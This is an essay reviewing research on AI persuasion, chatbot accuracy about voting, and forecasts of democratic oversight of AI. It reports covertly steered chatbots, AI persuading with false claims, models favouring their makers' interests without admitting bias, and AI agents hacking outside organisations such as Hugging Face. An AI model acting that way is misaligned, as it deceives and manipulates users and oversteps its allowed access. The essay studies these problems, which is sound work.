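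The same researchers have since tried to find out why it worked. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people, which changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the standard version of the first experiment, people's confidence in their theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell about as much when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the chat as a debate, or told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. The drop shrank, to 3.8 points, only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoning. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons did almost as well as a whole conversation.

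People seem to have responded mainly to the evidence, and less to the AI's pleasantness or supposed neutrality. That is encouraging for democratic oversight, because it suggests that many people will revise a false belief when someone answers their reasons for it. Costello and colleagues think a human with the same evidence at hand might do as well, but nobody knows enough to have that evidence ready for every theory.

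Most people did not give up their theory, though. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory and then chatted about it ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted about something else. The first experiment could detect only differences of about 6 points or more between versions, so trust or warmth may have added slightly to the effect.

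### Making documents and debates easier to follow

In 2024, a Stanford team tested an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The guide used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used whatever source they preferred. The comparison is fair because it tests the guide against what voters would otherwise have done. But the guide relied on a curated database, while an ordinary chatbot draws on sources across the internet.

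In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Governments need experts to regulate complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what the experts decide. American law has responded by demanding records and written reasons, but there are now so many that they are hard to follow too. For example, the US government took three years to revise a single number, its limit on fine particles in the air. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

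Earlier technology gave overseers more records, but human experts still had to read them. Caputo thinks AI could do much of the reading, so that a judge, a legislator or a citizen could easily find the assumptions behind a decision and question them. Because agencies will also use AI to make decisions, he proposes new safeguards. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each system. An update that in effect changed a rule would have to go through a legal procedure, as a change to the rule itself does. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly.

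The argument is plausible but untested. Many documents are obscure because of their length and jargon, which chatbots handle well. In the American consultation on downloadable AI models, for instance, a chatbot could have put the agency's questions into plain words for people who never replied. But AI makes writing easier as well as reading, and an industry group could use the same tools to send an agency thousands of long comments. AI also can't explain unpublished information, so it would help little with models that companies keep private.

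AI might also help citizens deliberate. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain write their opinions on a political question. An AI drafted a statement meant to express each group's common ground, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

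The method could reach far more people than a five-day citizens' jury can. But the participants wrote to the AI without talking to one another, so they could not question someone who disagreed. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that many projects of this kind offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". He sees more promise in using language models to translate, moderate and help people put their views into words, though he says this potential is largely unrealised.

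### Out-arguing the champions

In the conspiracy experiments, the AI usually argued for the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on questions where people can reasonably disagree. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a topic such as tax or health, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win £1,000.

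| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These shifts are measured against people who had chatted about something non-political. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap only a little. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally sent replies of about 294 words almost at once, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and about 12 under these limits.

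The AI also raised more money. The researchers offered people the chance to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and a chat with the AI increased it by about 21p.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is more worrying for public debate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An AI working for opponents of the invented accident-reporting bill could mention the rise from eight accidents to twelve along with thirty other points, and a voter would have no time to look into any of them. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so this doesn't mean that AI persuaders make more false claims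 than people do.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. A campaign would therefore do best to reach people shortly before a vote, if it could get them to talk to an AI at all.

### Steering people without telling them

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The problem was obvious, and a company that wanted to influence opinion would presumably be subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

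Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

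The hidden steering moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the answers had been votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance.

Hidden steering had few chances to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject mentioned. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the steered version were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

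The experiment is reassuring about one crude method, adding an instruction to the model, but a determined company could do more. It could train a model to hold a view, which might persuade better, or steer for years, although the weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing. Participants also knew they were in a study and that someone might try to persuade them, which may have made them more wary. But the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so steering on a more divisive issue would probably have even less effect.

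Open persuasion is limited instead by its reach, because few people seek out these conversations. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation just before a referendum, and each moved as far as the participants did, the result would shift by about one point. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. This also limits the good that AI can do, since a chatbot cannot correct a voter's mistake about an AI bill if the voter never mentions the bill.

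Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could catch covert steering by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. Auditors would have to pose as users of many kinds, though. MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but they warn voters against treating AI as a neutral source (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

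### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Questions about how to vote are a good test because they have right answers and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots in June 2026 on registration, identification and postal voting in ten American states, and compared their answers with official sources.

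In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, and 12% were wrong or out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. When asked leading questions based on false claims, such as claims about fraud in postal voting, the chatbots usually refuted the claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them.

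These figures probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes over voting rules. They also asked each question only once. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The two results are compatible, since a long answer can get a detail wrong without sending a voter to the wrong polling place.

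A chatbot's error rate should be compared with how well people would do without it. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the steering experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options in an election office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots have since become more accurate. Companies can also fix this kind of error fairly easily. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. The same fix would not work for questions such as whether an AI bill is a good idea, because nobody can compile an official list of right answers to them.

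### Asking an AI about its maker

A voter who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is usually using a product made by a company that the law would regulate. If a tobacco company ran the most popular health helpline, its advice on colds might be excellent, but callers would want to know whether it played down the risks of smoking.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models are easier on their own company's scandals than on other companies'. The study had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was. It found strong evidence of favouritism in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means total favouritism.

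Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek's model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly taking its data, and asked whether the story was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, because the claim was unproven and came from a competitor. That answer is defensible, and the slant shows up only when someone compares thousands of answers, which no ordinary user can do. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so a typical answer would be less lopsided. They do not know whether companies intended the slant. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users, and Anthropic has written that it does not want Claude to privilege the company's interests.

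*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in forecasts. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI on this question, and Google's model was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes the comparison less favourable to Claude. Many of the biases they found were small.

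The two studies had different results for OpenAI's models, perhaps because describing bad news and forecasting a market are different tasks. A company's models might therefore pass one test of impartiality and fail another. Google's models did not favour Google in either study, which suggests that developers can avoid this kind of bias.

Neither method can detect a slant that all the companies share, which is the bias that would matter most for democratic oversight. Both compare how a model treats its maker with how it treats rivals, so if every chatbot played down the case for strict rules on AI, every company would appear impartial. An auditor would need an outside standard, such as a summary of the arguments about a bill that its supporters and opponents both accept as fair.

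### Who gains and who is misled

People who know less about an issue can learn more from a chatbot but are less able to check its answers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. In the conspiracy experiments, where the AI had the stronger case, people with less education changed their minds slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance.

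If these patterns hold, less knowledgeable people gain more from an honest adviser and lose more to a dishonest one. The evidence is thin, because AI's lead over humans differs from its total effect, and neither finding comes from a test of reading or reasoning skill. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, but the effect was still large among those who trusted it little.

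Chatbots also give some people worse advice than others. Those in the voting study gave accurate and complete answers to 55% of questions in Spanish, 16 percentage points less than in English. Americans who struggle to read English may have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they get less reliable answers when they ask in Spanish.

### When the help outweighs the harm

AI is likely to improve public judgement if it is accurate more often than the sources it replaces, if people can turn to several independent suppliers, and if they can notice wrong answers. The accuracy condition is closest to being met, at least for factual questions and the better models.

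Independent suppliers matter because voters who all relied on one chatbot would share its mistakes. Suppose three chatbots each answer a question correctly 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently. At least two of them will then be right 96% of the time. If they have learned the same mistakes from the same websites, the figure stays near 88%. Competition also helps against favouritism, because a voter can ask one company's model about an incident at another company, but it doesn't help when all the suppliers want the same thing.

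Noticing a wrong answer is the hardest condition to meet. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly do it during a conversation, and people who rely on chatbots for answers may lose some of the skill it requires. But the design of a tool affects how well people catch errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Showing them the relevant passage let them judge about as accurately as reading the full text, and faster. AI-written explanations were also quick to read but made people less likely to spot errors.

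Someone who cannot judge an answer may still notice that two chatbots disagree and look for a better source. On AI policy, that source should be independent of the developers. A university or a public broadcaster could run an adviser that works from published laws, incident reports and the arguments on each side, and shows users the passages behind each answer. The adviser would probably have to run on some developer's model, but if that model had downloadable weights, the developer could not change the adviser's copy after auditors had tested it.

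## How far the evidence should move forecasts of democratic oversight

Disclosure and enforcement seem to limit oversight of AI more than the public's skill does, but that doesn't settle how much a decline in skill should change a forecast. People who agree that falling test scores are worrying may disagree by a factor of ten about how much they matter. Asking them to forecast a question with a set date and a clear answer would show how far apart they are.

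### A question that events can settle

One such question is whether, by the end of 2030, a given democracy will have adopted a binding rule on the developers of the most capable AI models, despite public opposition from at least one of them, and enforced it against one of them.

The word "binding" excludes companies' own promises. The question includes the condition about opposition because a rule that every developer welcomes may only require what they already do. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, but the governor vetoed it, so it would not count. Enforcement means a fine, a court judgment, or an order to change or withdraw a model, even if the company appeals, because an appeal could easily last beyond 2030. The question can still miss good oversight, because the answer would be no if companies obeyed a strict rule so well that no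 regulator had to act.

The EU comes closest to democratic oversight of AI. Its AI Act is binding, and Meta publicly refused to sign the accompanying code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers those requests on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test.

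The European Commission took just over a year to fine Apple and Meta under its new competition rules for digital markets, and two years from opening its case to fine X under its rules for online platforms. At that pace it has time to penalise an AI developer before 2030, so the chance that it will is probably better than even. California, New York and Illinois have also passed AI rules, according to METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates from an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Britain has no dedicated AI law to enforce.

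### What forecasters already expect

The closest published forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) in May and June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

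That question is easier than the one above because any of three governments can settle it and no company has to object, but harder because the government has to act before the release. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers, while those who expected a late one thought companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action.

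The Forecasting Research Institute summarises forecasters' reasons for early or late dates, and none concerns the public's reading or reasoning. The forecasters may have overlooked it, but they were free to raise anything they thought important.

Older forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, suggest that the chance of AI regulation depends heavily on the type of rule. In *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (will_aldred and Lawrence), 44 people gave an 83% chance in October 2024 that this would happen before 2030. Companies might well welcome such a law. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* stood at 20% for 2030 at about the same time, and at 16% a year later. In October 2025, 49 people gave a 60% chance to *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman,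 2025), an outcome that would mean outside testing still had gaps.

These forecasts come from small groups and are at least a year old. They also tend to cover whether rules are adopted, not whether they are enforced. For example, users put the probability at 99% in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). The question resolved yes in July 2024, two years before the Commission could impose fines under the Act.

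### How fast generations change an electorate

Suppose that voters are aged 18 to 79, which makes 62 birth years, and that each birth year is the same size. Every year one group enters the electorate and one leaves, so 1/62 of it, or 1.6%, changes. The effect on the average is:

yearly change in the average = (score of those entering − score of those leaving) / 62

Suppose new voters score 0.28 SD below the electorate's average, the size of the ten-year fall in PISA reading, and voters who leave the electorate score exactly at the average. The average would take 62 years, the time the electorate takes to turn over, to fall by the full 0.28 SD, so it falls by 0.0045 SD a year. By the end of 2030 it has fallen by only 0.018 SD. After ten years, 16% of the electorate is new and the average has fallen by 0.045 SD, or about 0.7 IQ points. The share of voters below the score that used to mark off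 the bottom 16% has then grown by about one percentage point.

These assumptions are simple, and changing them matters more than one might expect.

| Assumption | Change in the average after ten years |
|---|---|
| New voters 0.28 SD below average, departing voters at the average | −0.045 SD |
| Departing generation 0.15 SD below average | −0.021 SD |
| Departing generation 0.30 SD below average | +0.003 SD |
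| New voters turn out at 50%, everyone else at 70% | −0.034 SD |
| Each new birth year scores 0.028 SD lower than the last | −0.065 SD |
| Every adult loses 0.28 SD at once | −0.28 SD |

People now reaching 80 had less schooling than later generations and would probably score below average. Only the generational part of their low scores counts here. The part due to ageing cancels out, because everyone who stays in the electorate also gets a year older. If the generational part is as large as 0.30 SD, the average score of the electorate does not decline, even though its youngest members read worse than the pupils of 2015.

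In the example, lower turnout among the young reduces the effect by a quarter. Some of the young may also catch up, as Finns and Dutch people did between the ages of 15 and 30. But scores may keep falling. If the PISA trend continues for another decade, as in the fifth row of the table, the effect is still less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The period effect in the last row is the most worrying because it can happen without younger generations replacing older ones. Korean adults' literacy fell by 23 points, or about 0.46 SD, between the two rounds of the OECD's adult survey, which is ten times the change that generational replacement would produce in a decade. Most countries showed no significant change, but the survey could easily miss a period effect of 0.05 SD, which would be as large as the effect of ten years of replacement.

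### Beside the pace of AI

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out fifteen months earlier.

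METR uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, judged by how long human experts take, that an AI is predicted to complete half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has been doubling every four months. At that rate, it grows about eightfold in the year it takes to replace 1.6% of the electorate. If the trend held until the end of 2030, it would grow about 4,000-fold, though that figure should not be taken literally.

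There are good reasons to distrust the exact time horizon figures. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on its older set of tasks are unreliable, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The doubling time looks more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

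A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

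Points on an AI index cannot be converted into SDs of human reading, so the only fair comparison is of how long the changes take. Even if AI were improving at a tenth of METR's rate, its time horizon would more than double by the end of 2030, while generational replacement would have changed the electorate's reading skill by 0.018 SD. Some forecasters think the important decisions will come before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones. Most pupils who took PISA in 2025 will reach voting age in 2027 or 2028.

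People can also fall behind AI without their own abilities declining. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults recognise images from early AI models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Their eyesight presumably hasn't worsened. If judging AI gets harder in the same way, the public will have more trouble keeping up, whatever happens to test scores.

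### Three readings of the evidence

The apparent decline might be mostly an artefact of outdated questions, new test formats, unmotivated pupils and changes in who takes the tests. If so, every step of oversight works as well as it did before, and any weakness in oversight is due to secrecy and understaffed regulators.

Alternatively, people may have lost particular skills and habits, such as reading long texts, calculating without a tool or finishing what they start, while still reasoning as well as before. This would barely affect whether developers disclose information or whether a regulator's specialists can do their jobs. Journalists could still explain a problem, but fewer people would finish the article. Citizens would still care about AI, but they would misread figures more often and lose interest sooner, and some would not know whom to write to. The loss would mostly weaken the two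 steps that depend on ordinary citizens, which are caring about a problem and passing on the demand for action.

A broad decline, one that included reasoning ability, would weaken every step of oversight except disclosure, because legislators, inspectors and reporters would come from the same weaker population as voters. If the decline worked through generations, it would take decades to reach senior officials, most of whom are in their forties or older. Today's 15-year-olds will not run regulators until the 2050s.

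A loss of particular skills and habits fits the evidence best. Several independent tests show declines in teenagers' reading and mathematics, which are hard to explain as an artefact. But when the OECD held the population mix constant, adult numeracy rose in more countries than it fell. Political knowledge shows little sign of decline, and Norwegian conscripts did as well as before on matrix puzzles. The best evidence for a broad decline is the fall in German pupils' figural reasoning. Roughly, there might be a 30% chance that the apparent decline is an artefact, a 55% chance that people have lost particular skills and habits, and a 15% chance that the decline is broad.

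### A weaker public against weaker disclosure

The table below applies the three readings to a hypothetical democracy that has no binding rule yet. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds by the end of 2030 if the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to make disclosure and enforcement the weakest steps.

| Step | Artefact (no real decline) | Lost skills and habits | Broad decline | No decline, weaker disclosure |
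|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts become public | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Someone notices and explains | 95% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Enough people care | 90% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| The demand reaches officials | 70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Officials judge and act | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Someone enforces the rule | 60% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| All six | 17% | 15% | 11% | 11% |

The column for lost skills is based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every adult has already lost as much skill as teenagers lost in PISA reading. In the earlier example of a vote on an AI bill, a loss of that size cut the majority's chance of being right by about 4 percentage points, so a 5-point cut at each of the two public steps seems high.

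Weighting the three readings 30%, 55% and 15% gives an overall chance of about 15%, which is 2 percentage points lower than with no decline. If the decline affects voters only as younger generations replace older ones, the forecast for 2030 falls by about a tenth of a point. The evidence of decline should therefore lower this forecast by between almost nothing and 2 points.

Disclosure can move the total much further. Cutting the chance that facts become public from 60% to 40% lowers the total by 6 points, and raising it to 80% adds 6. A single law or company decision could plausibly cause either change. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Outside evaluators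 face limits too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually good access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but readers cannot check how they were reached.

This result depends on the inputs, and someone who thinks public concern is fragile could choose others. But because the chances multiply, the same proportional cut at any step lowers the overall chance equally. For a loss of public concern to do as much harm as the weaker disclosure in the table, the chance that enough people care would have to fall from 90% to 60%. That would be an odd prediction when about two thirds of Americans already say AI is moving too fast.

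The broad decline does as much harm as weaker disclosure, but only by weakening five steps at once, including those that depend on specialists. Such a decline is very unlikely by 2030, but it would deserve far more attention in a forecast about 2050.

The test also exaggerates the public's role, because governments sometimes act without much public demand. The EU began drafting its AI Act before most voters had used a chatbot.

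### Why decline could matter more than this

A small change can reverse an outcome that depends on a threshold, which smooth percentages don't show. An official either notices the flaw in a safety report or misses it, and a referendum can be decided by half a percentage point, as in the earlier example with misleading headlines. If such close calls are common, the 5-point reductions in the table are too small.

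The pool of specialists could also shrink proportionally more than average scores fall. The share of OECD pupils at the two highest reading levels fell from about 8% to 6% in ten years. In a country with 700,000 people in each birth year, that would mean about 42,000 strong readers instead of 56,000. A regulator needs only hundreds of staff, but it competes for them with newspapers, legislatures and much better-paying AI companies. These professions also tend to recruit from advantaged families, whose children's reading scores have recently fallen most.

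Losing skill may also make voters' errors more alike, because people who cannot work something out for themselves have to rely on someone else, and many will choose the same source. In the earlier model, raising the share of voters who copy one commentator from 22% to 32% doubles the correlation between any two voters, doing almost as much harm as the entire fall in reading. The table of readings treats skill and shared error as separate, so it leaves out this effect.

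The best argument for taking decline seriously in the next few years is that AI itself may cause it. In the earlier rough calculation, a permanent loss of skill among people who rely on chatbots for answers lowered the population's average by 0.08 SD. Generational replacement would take about 18 years to lower it that much, but chatbots could do so in two or three because they reach adults of every age. This is speculative, because no experiment has shown that the loss lasts, but it is the most likely way for the electorate's skills to change substantially before 2030.

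### Why it could matter less

Electorates with much lower IQ scores than today's have controlled powerful industries. American IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for most of the twentieth century, so voters in 1962 scored roughly one standard deviation lower than their grandchildren. That July, Washington Post reporter Morton Mintz revealed that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market after it caused severe birth defects in Europe. By October, Congress had passed a law making drug companies prove that their products worked, a requirement the industry had long resisted.

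Kelsey had the skill to doubt the company's evidence and the legal power to hold up its application, Mintz could report the story in a newspaper, and public alarm added pressure. A fall of 0.28 SD, or about 4 IQ points, would undo roughly fourteen years of the earlier gains in IQ scores, but today's voters would still score far above those of 1962. The comparison with 1962 is imperfect because the gains were probably narrower than a general rise in intelligence, and because drugs harm identifiable people in ways that an AI model may not.

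Timing also makes a large effect less likely. If AI advances as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments will make the main decisions before the weaker readers of 2025 make up much of the electorate. If it advances slowly, weaker generations of readers will have time to become a large share of voters, but schools will also have time to improve, and voters to learn which parties and groups to trust on AI. Decline matters most if AI advances over ten to thirty years, and only if nobody reverses the decline.

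Threats to democratic institutions are probably a larger danger to oversight than declining epistemic capacity, because a public without free elections cannot oversee AI however well it reads. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

AI may do the public more good than harm, for instance by explaining bills that few people would read. But current models are better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. AI may therefore be slowest to improve at judgement, which is what overseers most need help with.

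### What should change the forecast

The updates below are percentage-point changes to the invented democracy's starting chance of 17%. They come from adjusting the relevant steps in the sensitivity test, so they are no more exact than its inputs.

| Observation | Update |
|---|---|
| AI publicly causes a disaster | up 20 to 30 |
| A law makes developers publish every serious incident by name | up about 6 |
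| The EU fines a leading developer or orders it to change a model | up about 4 elsewhere; settles the question for the EU |
| The EU decides that its AI Act does not cover the hacking by AI agents | down about 3 elsewhere, more for the EU |
| Heavy redaction of outside evaluations becomes normal | down about 3 |
| Regulators' staff often fail to catch planted errors when working without AI | down about 2 |
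| Repeated tests show that adults of all ages have lost a quarter of an SD in literacy | down about 2 |
| A trial lasting a year or more finds that AI users lose 0.2 SD of unaided skill and don't regain it | down up to 1 |
| Paying pupils for right answers closes most of the gap with earlier PISA scores | up less than 1 |
| Reading scores fall by another 15 points in the next PISA round, in 2029 | down less than half a point |

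A disaster would move the forecast most because it would provide the facts and raise public concern at once, but one is fairly unlikely by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The resulting law might be bad and still count, since the forecast is only about whether the public gets its way.

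The PISA results should change a forecast for 2030 less than anything else in the table, though they will probably get the most press coverage. Another large fall in scores would matter much more for a forecast about 2050, especially if it occurred among the strongest readers.

Voluntary restraint by AI companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), gives the company's loss figures and discusses the measure's drawbacks. Companies might reach such limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining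 loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

If companies kept to limits they had set themselves, legislators would feel less pressure to act, so the forecast should fall by a point or two even though the world might be safer. If a legislature wrote the limits into law over a developer's objection, most of the steps in the table would already have succeeded, leaving only enforcement.
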